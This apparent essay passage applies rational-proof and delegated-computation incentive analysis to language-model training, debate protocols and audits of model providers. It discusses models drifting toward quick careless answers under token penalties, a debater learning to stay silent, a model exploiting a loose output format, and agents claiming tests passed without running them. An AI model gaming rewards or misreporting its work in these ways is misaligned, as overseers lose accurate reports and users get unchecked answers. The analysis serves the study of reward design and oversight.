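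Campanelli and colleagues proved in 2024, under a weaker assumption, that rational proofs for NP with only logarithmic communication are impossible, so they turned to rational arguments. Trying every conversation doesn't solve the problem for rational arguments, because the conversation with the highest payment may contain a cryptographic forgery that no realistic prover could find.

Their construction covers every computation that takes polynomial time, and they designed it to run on ordinary hardware. It treats two kinds of data differently:

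- Only the prover has the intermediate values of the computation. It encodes them as polynomials and commits to those with a cryptographic scheme, which lets it prove a polynomial's value at any point the verifier chooses.
- The verifier can look up the program and the input. The prover evaluates polynomials that encode them, and backs up each value with the 2015 circuit protocol. This takes much less work than a cryptographic proof.

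If the cryptographic checks fail, the verifier pays nothing. If they pass, it pays the smallest of the rewards from the individual rational proofs, so the prover can't make up for a lie in one by doing well in the others.

For a computation of *T* steps, the prover's work is proportional to *T* · log *T*, and the verifier's work grows logarithmically with the input size when the answer is short. An earlier construction by Guo and colleagues uses only two messages, while this protocol uses a logarithmic number. But the earlier construction relies on *fully homomorphic encryption*, a way of computing on encrypted data that is still very slow, and its prover's work can grow as a higher power of *T*.

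The 2024 guarantee is stand-alone. Campanelli and colleagues show that a false answer lowers the expected reward, but they don't prove that their protocol can be used repeatedly, though they mention the 2015 and 2017 protocols as reusable. To use it with a queue, a designer would have to find the false answer that takes the least work while still getting past the cryptographic checks, then compare its effort share with its chance of passing the rational proofs. A small reward gap doesn't settle whether the protocol is safe to reuse, because a lie that is hard to catch may also save little work.

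### Giving the same program to two provers

A verifier that checks one random step is unlikely to find a single lie. With a second prover, it can go straight to the step where the two disagree. In *Outsourcing Computation*, Kong, Peikert and colleagues (2019) use this to design a payment scheme that includes the provers' computing costs.

The verifier gives both provers the same program and a new key for the hash function. Each prover privately sends back the answer, the number of steps, and the root of a hash tree covering the contents of memory at every step. If the reports match, the verifier pays both without further checking.

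If the roots differ, the verifier asks both provers for the hashes one level down and follows the first pair that differs, continuing down the tree until it reaches the first block of memory on which the provers disagree. It then asks for the block at the previous step. If the provers agree on that block, the verifier computes the next one itself and sees who is wrong. If they don't, at least one of them has contradicted its own tree, and the verifier can find out which by checking the hashes. Similar checks settle disagreements about the answer or the number of steps.

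The number of exchanges is proportional to log *S* + log *T*. For a trillion-step program that uses one megabyte of memory in blocks of 32 bytes, the tree has about 55 levels (own calculation). Unlike in the midpoint protocol, the verifier never has to read a complete configuration.

The provers have more work because they must keep the tree up to date. Each step changes only a small part of memory, so they can do this by recomputing the hashes above that part. Kong and colleagues put the overhead at a factor of about log *S*, which in the one-megabyte example means about 15 hashes per step just for the memory. A hash usually takes far longer than a simple machine step, so in practice updating the tree could take hundreds of times as long as running the program. Hashing memory less often would reduce this, but the verifier would then have to recompute more steps to settle a dispute.

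The verifier discourages two provers from sending the same made-up report by paying the winner of a dispute much more than provers whose reports match, as with the bounties of Belenkiy and colleagues. Suppose an honest computation, including the tree, costs 1,000, a dispute costs at most 50, and the verifier allows a profit of 100. Under Kong and colleagues' formula, each prover gets 1,100 if the reports match, and the winner of a dispute gets 2,300. Two provers that send the same made-up report keep about 1,100 each. If one of them secretly does the work and exposes the other, it keeps 2,300 − 1,050 = 1,250 (own calculation).

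Kong and colleagues prove that, with suitable payments, honest computation by both provers is the only *Nash equilibrium*. With any other pair of strategies, at least one prover could do better by changing its own. The result holds even if the provers talk to each other, as long as they can't make binding promises, such as agreeing to share their winnings. When one prover is honest, the mechanism doesn't depend on luck as a single random check does. The other prover's false report leads to a dispute, which the honest prover always wins and the dishonest one almost always loses.

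The proof covers one program at a time, and when programs are queued, the mechanism has the same weakness as the bounties. If a made-up report takes a thousandth of the effort of an honest one, two lazy provers can each collect about 1.1 million with the effort of one honest computation. The verifier would have to offer about that much for winning a single dispute to make exposing the other prover worthwhile (own calculation).

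Honest work is still an equilibrium in a queue, because a prover who makes up reports earns almost nothing when its partner is honest. But it is no longer the only equilibrium. Two provers can both stay lazy without a binding promise, because neither gains by exposing the other.

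## Applying the calculation to a model in training

In reinforcement learning, a developer grades a language model's answers and adjusts the model to make the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. The model takes the place of the prover, and the grader takes the place of the verifier. The grader may be a person, another model or a program that compares answers with a key. The reward is a score instead of money, and the cost is elapsed time or the number of *tokens*, the word fragments that the model generates.

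Suppose careful reasoning gets 90% of a set of problems right and takes 8,000 tokens per problem, while quick answers are right 50% of the time and take 500 tokens each. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. Whether training favors careful reasoning or quick answers depends on how token use affects the score.

### Free tokens, priced tokens and shared budgets

If tokens are free, careful work scores 0.9 and quick work 0.5, so training favors careful work.

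If the developer deducts λ for every token, careful work scores 0.9 − 8,000λ and quick work scores 0.5 − 500λ. Quick work scores higher once λ exceeds 0.4/7,500, or about 5.3×10⁻⁵. A large enough reward for correct answers makes careful work score higher again, as it did for a prover with a single problem.

Suppose the model has 8,000 tokens in total and at least 16 problems. It can use the tokens on one careful answer, which earns 0.9, or on 16 quick answers, which earn 8 in total. As with a prover's queue, multiplying the reward doesn't change which option earns more. If the score is reward per token, quick work scores about nine times as much as careful work, and multiplying the reward doesn't change that ratio either.

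Deducting *d* for each wrong answer helps. The careful total becomes 0.9 − 0.1*d* and the quick total becomes 8 − 8*d*, so careful work scores higher once *d* exceeds about 0.9. The table compares the arrangements (own calculation).

| How tokens count | Careful work | Quick answers | If a right answer earns 2 instead of 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.80 against 1.00 |
| 0.0001 off per token | 0.10 | 0.45 | 1.00 against 0.95 |
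| 8,000 tokens for 16 problems | 0.90 | 8.00 | 1.80 against 16.00 |
| The same, with 0.9 off per wrong answer | 0.81 | 0.80 | 1.71 against 8.80 |

As the last row shows, the deduction has to grow with the reward. It also has to be larger when quick answers are more accurate. If they are right 80% of the time, careful work is the better strategy only when the deduction for a wrong answer is more than about 3.8. This fix is easier in training than in a rational proof because a training score can be negative without anyone putting down a deposit. But if the model can leave a question blank for a score of zero, a deduction of 0.9 makes a blank better than any answer with less than a 47% chance of being right, and a deduction of 3.8 raises that threshold to 79% (own calculation).

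Quick work is sometimes the right outcome. If someone can easily tell right answers from wrong ones, for example by running a program against tests, a mix of eight right and eight wrong answers is worth more to them than a single careful answer. The deduction for a wrong answer should reflect the harm it does when nobody catches it.

*Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Tian and Yang, 2026) trains agents that build machine learning systems to maximize long-term reward per unit of time. The method estimates the current rate of reward and charges each action for its time at that rate. In the example, with tokens in place of time, a model that gives only quick answers earns 0.001 per token. At that rate, a careful answer earns 0.9 but is charged 8 for its tokens, for a net of −7.1, while a quick answer nets 0. Doubling the reward doubles the rate and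 therefore the charge (own calculation). A shared budget thus acts like a length penalty whose charge per token rises with the reward.

### Which training arrangements create each case

The standard training setup does not penalize a model for using more tokens. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) notes that a model usually gets the same reward for a correct answer of 50 tokens as for one of 2,000.

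Length penalties reduce a model's reward as it uses more tokens. The survey *Stop Overthinking* (2025) reports that the developers of Kimi k1.5 used one in training. Another survey, *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), describes variants that are more lenient on long answers, or that adjust the penalty during training according to the model's accuracy. Some designers apply the penalty only to correct answers, so that shortening a wrong answer doesn't increase the reward. In the example, this raises the threshold only slightly, from 5.3×10⁻⁵ to 5.8×10⁻⁵ per token (own calculation).

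A token limit on each answer works differently, because length doesn't affect the reward until the answer passes the limit, and then the answer usually gets nothing. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) notes that this happens even to answers that would have been correct if finished. Suppose careful answers vary in length, and the limit cuts off some of them regardless of whether they were going to be right. Careful work still gets a higher average reward than fast work until the limit cuts off more than 44% of its answers (own calculation). Beyond that point the developer has to raise the limit, because a larger reward for correct answers still gives nothing to those cut off.

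Some designs build a token or time limit into the task itself. In one experiment in *Engagement Process* (2026), an answer earns a reward of 1 only if it is correct and no longer than the budget requested for that problem. *Timely Machine* (2026) instead uses a time limit that includes tool delays as well as the time the model spends generating text. Both grade each task separately, so tokens or seconds saved on one problem can't earn anything on another.

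A shared budget exists only where designers create one. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives a model three mathematics problems at once with a joint limit of 5,120 tokens and rewards the share it answers correctly. The sequel, *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), uses a limit of 8,000 tokens. Wrong and unfinished answers both count as zero.

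The sequel also has a formula for the opportunity cost. If extra reasoning raises the chance of solving one problem by Δ*p* but crowds out other answers, the expected score changes by

(Δ*p* − the sum of the success chances of the answers crowded out) / *N*,

where *N* is the number of problems. With three problems and 8,000 tokens, careful work on one raises its chance by 0.4 and crowds out two quick answers worth 0.5 each, a net loss of 0.6 right answers. The advantage of quick work is far smaller than with 16 problems, since the model runs out of problems before it runs out of tokens. With 9,000 tokens, one careful answer and two quick ones do best, at 1.9 right answers against 1.5 for three quick ones (own calculation).

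Yang and colleagues want this competition between problems because it encourages shorter reasoning without needing a length penalty. Their proof that concise answers earn more assumes that these answers are as likely to be right as longer ones, which isn't true of the quick answers in the example.

The reward for correct formatting may push the model further toward quick work. In the first of the two papers, the model receives this reward only if all three answers appear in the required form. Like the constant in Brier's rule, it rewards answering at all, whether or not the answers are right. The second paper gives accuracy a weight of 2 and format a weight of 1. If both rules apply, three quick answers score 2.0, while one careful answer with two unfinished ones scores 0.6 (own calculation).

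A test can also impose a shared budget. *SmartThinker* (2025) includes an evaluation in which a model works through 30 competition problems until it uses up a shared token budget, and the score is the number solved. A developer who chose between models by such a score would favor quick work even if the training did not.

### Where the analogy is weak

Unlike a rational prover, a model in training doesn't have to work out which strategy earns the most. In GRPO, a common training method, the model attempts the same problem several times, and the algorithm makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. The algorithm can only reinforce what the model already does occasionally. If a model gives a quick answer once in a thousand attempts and the algorithm compares eight attempts at a time, only about one group in 125 contains a quick answer (own calculation). A badly designed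 score may therefore do no harm for a while. But once quick answers appear and score well, they become more frequent.

GRPO also changes what a multiplier does, because it divides each score by the spread of scores within its group. Multiplying the whole score therefore has almost no effect, even when the score includes a length penalty. The developer has to raise the weight on correctness alone or lower the penalty. When every attempt in a group gets the same score, correctness provides no training signal. Yang and colleagues explain that this happens when a short limit cuts off every attempt before it reaches an answer. Even if the calculation shows that careful work would score best under a different limit, training then has no signal to move the model toward it.

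The cost of computation also matters in training only if it affects the score or the update. The developer's spending on electricity and processors affects neither unless someone includes it in the formula. A token limit can discourage careful work or have little effect on it, depending on how training treats the answers that are cut off. The report on the training system *DAPO* (2025) describes penalizing these answers by default, tests leaving them out of the update, and proposes a penalty that grows with length near the limit. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compares leaving cut-off answers out with penalizing them. If the developer leaves them out, the remaining careful answers in the example still average 0.9 however many are cut off, provided that length and accuracy are unrelated (own calculation).

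The verifier of a rational proof can't see how much computation a prover does, but a developer can count a model's tokens exactly. The developer can therefore measure how accuracy depends on effort instead of relying on the Unique Inner State Assumption. In the example, a quick answer takes 6.25% of the effort of a careful one and earns 56% of the reward. To pass the effort-share test, quick answers could be right at most 5.6% of the time (own calculation). Many problems with only a few plausible answers will fail this test.

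Graders also make mistakes. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, note that human judgment is fallible and that developers usually train reward models to approximate it from a limited number of samples. If a grader accepts one wrong answer in five, quick work starts to earn more reward than careful work at a penalty of 4.3×10⁻⁵ per token instead of 5.3×10⁻⁵. With a shared budget, the deduction for a wrong answer has to rise from 0.9 to about 1.4. The problem is worse if the grader accepts wrong answers from quick work more often than those from careful work. If it catches every wrong answer from careful work but accepts more than 80% of those from quick work, quick work earns more even with no token penalty (own calculation).

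### Repairs that carry over

Suppose the grader checks five answers from each group of problems and gives a reward only if all five are right. A model can answer 16 groups quickly with the effort it takes to answer one carefully. The careful group earns a reward 59% of the time, while the 16 quick groups together earn 0.5 of a reward on average, so careful work earns more even under a shared budget. With four checks it would earn less, 0.66 to 1.00 (own calculation). However, a model that starts out giving quick answers earns a reward for only one group in 32, so it has few rewards to learn from. Yang and colleagues count each right answer separately for this reason. A developer would probably have to start with partial credit and tighten the rule as accuracy improved.

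**Random audits.** If human grading is expensive, the developer can grade a random tenth of the answers and train only on those. A deduction of 0.9 for each error is again enough (own calculation), but the scores are noisier for the same number of answers, and the model must have no way to tell which answers will be graded. Giving full marks to the ungraded answers, as in the scheme of fines for outsourced computing, would require a deduction of about 18 for each error found. Leaving them out is simpler, and the developer can do so because nobody owes a model payment for its work.

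Random checks can also work inside one long answer if no single step decides the result. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give the example of a claim that holds if most papers in a field support it. If a model says that two-thirds of them do and the claim is false, at least a sixth of all the papers must be mislabeled, so checking one of the supposedly supporting papers at random exposes an error at least a quarter of the time. If the model says that 50 out of 99 do, one mislabeled paper is enough to make the claim false, and a single random check may have only a 2% chance of finding it (own calculation). Mathematical proofs are usually like the second case, because one wrong step can invalidate them.

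If a grader asks for an explanation only after seeing the answer, the model can compute just the part in question, like the adaptive provers described earlier. In *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), a single prover sends checksums of its intermediate questions and answers before the verifier asks about any of them. Spot checks are then enough if a small share of errors wouldn't change the result. A developer who runs the model doesn't need checksums, because they can save the full transcript before asking questions. It is harder to ensure that the transcript consists of steps whose correctness supports the answer. A model may be able to write plausible steps without doing the computation, just as a prover can guess the values of many gates.

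### What debate protocols assume about computing cost

In *AI debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue over an answer and a human judges the result. The aim is to let the judge settle questions too hard to check directly. The original analysis assumed both debaters had unlimited computing power, so it did not consider whether the honest side would have enough to win.

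In the 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, an honest debater can win a debate about a task of *T* steps with about *T* log *T* steps of its own, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Their simplest protocol works like the midpoint protocol for long programs, except that the second debater, not a coin toss, decides which half to examine. A debater that has done the computation itself knows which half is wrong, so the debate always ends at a false step, and the judge has to check only that step. If the task depends on judgments that vary from person to person, the honest debater needs about *K*²*T* log *T* steps, where *K* measures how strongly the result depends on those judgments.

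The honest side can therefore win with a feasible amount of computation, but the payoffs depend only on who wins and don't subtract anything for computing. Suppose a win earns 1 and a loss 0, the first debater is right 90% of the time, and the second needs 8,000 tokens to check its work. Checking wins one debate in ten, so it earns 0.1 on average before any deduction for tokens. Saying nothing earns 0 and uses no tokens. Silence becomes the better choice when the deduction per token exceeds 1.25×10⁻⁵, less than a quarter of the deduction at which quick answers overtook careful ones. If the first debater improves to 99%, the threshold falls by another factor of ten (own calculation). This matters because, once training is over, the developer is supposed to trust the first model's answer unless the second one objects, and a second model that had learned to stay silent would appear to approve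 everything.

The 2023 protocols also require a complete argument that a human could in principle check. Without one, a dishonest debater can make false claims that take far more computation to refute than to produce. For example, it can claim that a number is prime, split the possible factors into ranges, and claim that each range contains none. A quick test may show that the number isn't prime, but finding the range with the false claim can require factoring the number, which may be far beyond both debaters' abilities. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

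*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the second debater's task from finding the false claim to assigning a probability to each subclaim. The first debater then tries to show that one of the probabilities is too high or too low. If neither side can locate the error, the first debater can't gain much by hiding it. An honest argument must be stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims have only a limited effect on the conclusion. A July 2026 revision corrected the definition of stability because the earlier one had caused an error in the main theorem.

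The honest estimator needs effort "comparable" to its opponent's only in a loose sense. Under the theorem, its circuit can have size proportional to *q* · 2^(3*q*) · *nd*²/η², and every gate may call the opponent's strategy. Here *q* is the number of subclaims per round, *d* the number of rounds, *n* the length of the input and η the tolerated error in the payoff. To guarantee mostly correct answers, η must be smaller than the honest debater's guaranteed payoff, 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where ρ measures how unstable the argument is. With five subclaims, ten rounds, 1,000-bit inputs, ρ = 2 and η at a tenth of that payoff, the formula gives about 7×10¹⁸ before constants, although the full tree of subclaims has fewer than ten million endpoints (own calculation). This is an upper limit, and much smaller estimators may work. But the proof shows only that a suitable estimator exists. Constructing it requires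 the true answers, so the theorem doesn't limit how much training it would take to find one.

The payoffs here, which can be small, also leave out computing costs. In the same example, the honest first debater is guaranteed only about 0.0005. If its side of the debate takes 8,000 tokens, a computing cost of 6×10⁻⁸ per token cancels that guarantee (own calculation).

Li and colleagues' October 2026 protocol reduces the second debater's work. The second debater checks whether the argument depends too heavily on individual subclaims, then picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure. It can do this without determining which subclaims are true. The honest first debater does most of the computation, since it must solve all the subclaims it presents in every round. Honesty is a *dominant strategy* for both debaters (the best choice whatever the other does),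 but only when winning is all that counts.

A single debate catches a false answer with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ, and Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do fundamentally better. With ρ = 2 and d = 10 rounds, this minimum is 1 in 1,024. If a false answer takes 6.25% of the honest effort and the judge catches it only at this minimum rate, the developer would have to run about 2,800 debates, and reward the first debater only for winning them all, to reduce the false answer's chance of reward to the 6.25% that the effort-share test requires (own calculation).

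## What experiments and audits show about models and providers under compute pressure

The previous section compared careful and quick work using invented figures. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives real ones for Qwen-4B, a small model, with step-by-step reasoning on and off. Turning reasoning on raised the share of problems it got right from 53.0% to 77.1% and its average token use from 1,943 to 8,728.

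At these figures, quick answers score higher once the penalty per token exceeds about 3.6×10⁻⁵ of the reward for a right answer. Under a shared budget, they earn about three times as much reward per token, because they use 22% as many tokens as longer answers and earn 69% as much reward (own calculation). So at least one real model has the incentive that the calculation describes, though these figures don't show whether training makes models act on it.

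A tight limit on answer length can also make quick answers more accurate than reasoned ones. In a pilot with 200 problems per test, *The Coupling Tax* (2026) compared Qwen3-8B's quick and reasoning modes under caps on output. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, quick answers were right 89.0% of the time with 140 tokens, and reasoned answers were right 56.9% of the time with 460. On the harder MATH-500 set, quick answers were right 47.5% of the time and reasoned answers 19.5%. The reasoned answers on MATH-500 averaged exactly 1,024 tokens, which suggests that the cap cut off nearly all of them.

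### Three length rewards from 2025

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, give a wrong answer nothing and a right one

1 − α · σ((length − mean) / spread).

The mean and spread come from the model's correct answers to the same problem, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the deduction between 0 and α. A correct answer therefore earns more than 1 − α, however long it is.

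This limits how much accuracy a model can give up and still gain under the rule. A careful strategy with accuracy *c* scores at least *c*(1 − α), and a quick one with accuracy *q* scores at most *q*. The quick strategy can score higher only if it gives up less than a fraction α of the careful strategy's accuracy. In the invented example with accuracies of 90% and 50%, α would have to exceed 0.44 (own calculation). But the limit applies to one comparison at a time. As answers get shorter, their mean length falls, and a model that no longer produces long answers can lose accuracy again in the next round.

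They trained two models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on 3,200 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each problem per update. For the 7B model, an α of 0.1 shortened answers on MATH-500 from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800 and lowered accuracy by one point. On AIME 2024, a competition exam, an α of 0.2 shortened answers from 14,000 tokens to 9,000 and lowered accuracy by two points. The paper calls this a 30% reduction in length, but it is 36%. AIME has only 30 questions, so a two-point drop is less than one question.

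Only part of that saving comes from the penalty, because answers also got shorter when α was zero. Across the comparison, an α of 0.2 saved 22% on AIME relative to training without a penalty. If that figure applies to the 7B model, the penalty accounts for only about half of the 5,000 tokens saved (own calculation).

*L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) puts a target length into the prompt. Its first reward rule gives 1 point for a right answer and deducts 0.0003 for each token above or below the target. This deduction is far above the per-token threshold for Qwen-4B, but the rule doesn't reward rushing. If the prompt asks for 3,600 tokens, a right answer of 500 tokens scores 0.07 (own calculation). The trained model was about 1% less accurate than the same model trained without length targets, and the difference was mainly on AIME.

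Aggarwal and Welleck's second rule treats the target as a maximum. A wrong answer earns nothing, and a right answer earns 0.5 if it is exactly as long as the target and up to 1 if it is shorter. With a target of 3,600 tokens, training should therefore favor answers of about 1,900 tokens or less if they are right more than half as often as full-length ones (own calculation). Aggarwal and Welleck nevertheless found that this version matched the unconstrained model, often with as few as half the tokens of the first version. Perhaps shorter answers to these problems are nearly as accurate. Training under the second rule also lasted only 120 steps, which may be too few for the model to learn to give up accuracy for shorter answers.

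The third rule comes from *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, Du and colleagues, 2025). Among several attempts at the same problem, the shortest gets a length reward of +0.5 and the longest −0.5, with the others in between. A wrong answer can receive the deduction but not the bonus. The length reward is added to the reward for correctness with an adjustable weight. The short-answer model scored 60.8 on AIME with an average of 3,272 tokens, against 77.5 for the long-answer model, a gap of about five questions. On MATH-500 the scores were 94.6 and 96.2. The loss was much larger on the harder exam, but the models may differ in more than the length reward, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

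### Raising the price

A stronger test of the parallel varies only the size of the penalty. Arora and Zanette raised the penalty, α, from 0 to 0.4 in steps. Accuracy fell throughout as answers got shorter, and it fell noticeably more at the largest value. They think the answers shortened too fast for the model to adapt.

*Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) reports the same pattern for coefficients of 0.5, 1 and 2 under two reward designs. A larger coefficient made both answer length and training accuracy fall faster. The model also lost more accuracy for the same reduction in length. This suggests that the speed of the change matters as well as where it ends. Speed would not matter for a rational prover, which would pick the best strategy for the new coefficient.

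*COLLATOR* (2026) describes a system that divides tasks among several language models. Doubling its token coefficient from 0.75 to 1.5 saved 30–33% of tokens and changed accuracy on three benchmarks by at most 0.66 points. Doubling the coefficient again saved more tokens but lost more accuracy. This pattern may indicate a threshold, but with only three settings, it could also reflect ordinary diminishing returns.

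Some of the accuracy loss comes from the training algorithm rather than from the size of the length penalty, α. Arora and Zanette give an example in which every attempt at a problem is correct and rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. If the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does, the shortest answer's advantage is √3 whatever the value of α. Reducing the penalty a hundredfold would therefore not weaken the push toward short answers on problems the model always solves. In their experiment, dividing by the standard deviation made answers shorten very quickly, and accuracy fell sharply.

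The same effect may help explain why training can be more stable when the length penalty applies only to correct answers. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* credits an earlier method, Short-RL, with demonstrating this improvement and calls the reason an open question. Applying the penalty to wrong answers too makes little difference to the incentive calculation alone. But when every attempt at a problem fails, only length distinguishes the attempts, and the division turns even a small penalty into a strong signal to give up sooner.

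Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, also attribute the loss of accuracy under length penalties to the optimization. They used the simplest penalty, cutting off long answers, but normalized rewards over the whole batch and changed how the algorithm samples problems and limits its updates. Output length fell by more than 70%, and accuracy was higher than with the earlier methods they compared. This result weakens any argument that infers, from lower accuracy under a length penalty alone, that a careless strategy earns more reward.

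### Shorter answers that cost nothing

Several experiments found that penalizing long answers did not reduce accuracy. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with and without a length penalty, both under a 4,096-token limit. The penalty further shortened answers on MATH-500 while preserving accuracy. In *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025), a 7B model could still answer GSM8K problems correctly after a penalty had removed 90% of its reasoning. The 1.5B model shortened its answers much less.

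*Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) reports that a length penalty of up to half a point improved both accuracy and efficiency on Flawed Fictions, a task about stories with a yes-or-no answer. The paper suggests this is because a length penalty may suit long reasoning that ends in a binary choice, though it may be harder to balance in long-form writing.

These results count against the parallel. In a rational proof, the honest prover does only the work that the correct computation requires, so doing less means leaving out part of it. A model's usual answer length is only a product of its earlier training. *Ring-Zero* (2026), a report on training a trillion-parameter model, illustrates how answers lengthen when training doesn't penalize extra tokens. Even on simple questions that the model answered correctly at the first attempt, its answers kept getting longer as training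 continued. If a tenth of the tokens give the same accuracy, that tenth is closer to the work the question requires, and removing the rest isn't careless.

*Implicit Compression Regularization* offers some evidence for this reading. Early in training, longer answers were less likely to be correct than shorter ones, so the length penalty and the correctness reward both favored shorter answers. This relationship weakened as answers got shorter. A study that stops early may therefore cover only the period when shortening answers is harmless.

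### Whether hard problems pay for the savings

A fixed penalty per token reduces the reward more on problems that need long answers. *The Halt Vector* (2026) examined eight attempts at each of 3,000 problems and found that correct answers averaged about 2,342 tokens on easy problems and 7,365 on hard ones. At the threshold penalty for Qwen-4B, the average correct answer would lose 8% of its reward on easy problems and 26% on hard ones (own calculation).

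The penalty formula can make this much worse. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a common formula that gives a reward of 1 − γ × length for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With γ at 0.0002, the easy answer gets 0.53 and the hard one −0.47, so the model would score higher by getting the hard problem wrong (own calculation). Arora and Zanette's rule avoids this because it compares an answer only with other correct answers to the same problem. Relative to training without a penalty, their model used 22% fewer tokens on AIME and 77% fewer on GSM8K. It saved more on the easier problems, which is what a developer would want and the opposite of a prover skimping on the hardest work.

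Other designers explicitly lower the length penalty for hard problems. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) multiplies this penalty on correct answers by a power of the model's success rate on the problem. With a power of 1, a problem the model solves a quarter of the time carries a quarter of the full penalty. *CODA* (2026) derives a per-token penalty for each question, with lower penalties for harder ones. The derivation assumes that extra tokens help at least as much on hard questions as on easy ones.

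That assumption fails when tokens are scarce. *Predictive Scheduling for Efficient Inference-Time Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) divides a fixed budget into steps of 16 tokens and gives each step to the problem with the largest expected gain. When the budget is small, most of it goes to easy problems, because hard ones improve only after many tokens. As the budget grows, more goes to medium problems and then to hard ones. A score-maximizing model under a tight shared budget would therefore neglect the hard problems that CODA is meant to protect.

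Calculations of this kind don't always predict the results of training. *The Halt Vector* estimated that a single length limit would leave about 52% of problems without a useful training signal, while separate limits for each problem would leave 1%. In training, the penalty with a single limit did better than every version with separate limits. It shortened answers on a set of competition problems by 5.9%, from 6,280 tokens to 5,911, while accuracy fell from 0.813 to 0.803.

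### Shared budgets at test time

Two benchmarks from August 2026 give a model several problems and one budget to share among them, as in Campanelli and Gennaro's counterexample. Both test models that are already trained, so neither shows how training under a shared budget would affect their behavior.

*Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) gives a model an exam that shows the point value of each question. The model reasons about the whole exam in one stretch, within a fixed token limit and in any order. It then gives its final answers in a separate step that doesn't count toward the limit. *R^3-Bench* (2026) uses contests in which the model may choose which problems to attempt. Both papers conclude that models are poor at dividing limited reasoning among problems.

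The theory assumes a prover that divides its effort in the most profitable way, so the models' poor rationing counts against applying it directly. A model that can't ration well may waste its budget instead of exploiting it. The scoring rules also differ from those in the counterexample. In the exam, a guess uses none of the shared budget, so a model can reason carefully about one question and still guess the rest. The contest prompt includes an instruction not to fabricate answers merely to complete every problem, so a model that obeys will leave problems blank even where a guess would raise its expected score.

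### Skipped work and claimed checks

It is impossible to tell from token counts alone whether a shorter answer leaves out something necessary. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this problem for a model that predicts what a user will want to search for. A short output may mean that the user's intention is obvious, or that the model has guessed a popular query without using the input. In the second case, the model behaves much like the prover that announces 900 for every string.

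Under a fixed length penalty, this model gave direct predictions with little visible reasoning, but only for a time. With continued pressure and no separate check on quality, the reasoning disappeared faster than the model could learn to keep its predictions based on the input. Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to showing a length penalty producing a careless prover. The report's remedy is to reward brevity only when the query remains good.

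Aggarwal and Welleck found that words associated with self-correction and verification were about twice as frequent in 4,096-token answers as in 512-token ones, after adjusting for length. Words that introduce conclusions were two to ten times as frequent. So a tighter limit reduced visible checking proportionally more than it reduced length, but it reduced conclusion-drawing at least as much. The short answers weren't necessarily careless. At around 750 tokens, the model trained under the second rule averaged 46.2% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 41.0% for a similar model without reasoning training. Word frequency is also an imperfect measure of checking, because a model can write "let me check" without checking anything.

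Models can also behave badly in training for reasons unrelated to token penalties. In one *Ring-Zero* experiment, the model exploited a loosely defined output format, and its answers quickly grew longer while the reward stayed flat. Using more tokens carried no penalty, so a shortage of compute can't explain this behavior.

An agent may say its tests passed when it never ran them because it was short of tokens or time, or because it learned in training that graders reward a confident report. One incident isn't enough to tell which. An experimenter would have to repeat the task with different token or time limits and compare the agent's claims with the log of commands it ran. If false claims become more common as the limits tighten, the shortage is part of the cause. If they are just as common under generous limits, the cause is the grader or some other part of training.

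### Providers that pay for their own computing

A company that sells access to a language model resembles a prover more closely than the model does. The company receives money and pays for its hardware, and its customers usually see only text, so it can keep the difference if it delivers cheaper work than it promised.

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied how a customer could detect whether a provider is running a smaller model than advertised, or a *quantized* one, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits and so needs less memory and computation. They tested existing detection methods on substitutions they had set up themselves.

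The first method is to train a classifier to recognize a model's style. Earlier work had reported about 98% accuracy in telling different models apart and about 80% for larger and smaller models from the same series. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers on 10,000 samples from each version of four models and tested them on another 1,000. The classifiers distinguished the original from an 8-bit version with 48.7% to 51.65% accuracy, no better than guessing.

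Asking the model what it is doesn't help either. In 500 queries per model, the answers usually named the model's family and developer, but direct questions about its size or whether it was quantized succeeded less than 5% of the time. A provider can also add a hidden instruction that tells the model to claim another identity.

The third method, which Gao and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares the whole distribution of outputs with samples from a trusted copy. Cai and colleagues set it to flag an honest provider 5% of the time. For smaller quantized models, it caught the substitution less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5%, which is about as often as it flagged an honest provider.

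By the effort-share test, this gives little protection. Suppose the substitute halves the compute per query, so a provider can serve twice as many customers on the same hardware. If each test has a 20% chance of detecting the substitution, an auditor would have to run five independent tests and withhold payment after any failure to make substitution unprofitable. An honest provider would then lose its payment 23% of the time. If the chance is 5%, no number of tests is enough (own calculation).

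Providers can also adapt to the audit. They can mix answers from the advertised model with answers from a substitute, or recognize well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the advertised model. The adaptive prover uses the second strategy when it computes only what the verifier will check. To counter it, auditors similarly have to make their queries look like ordinary ones.

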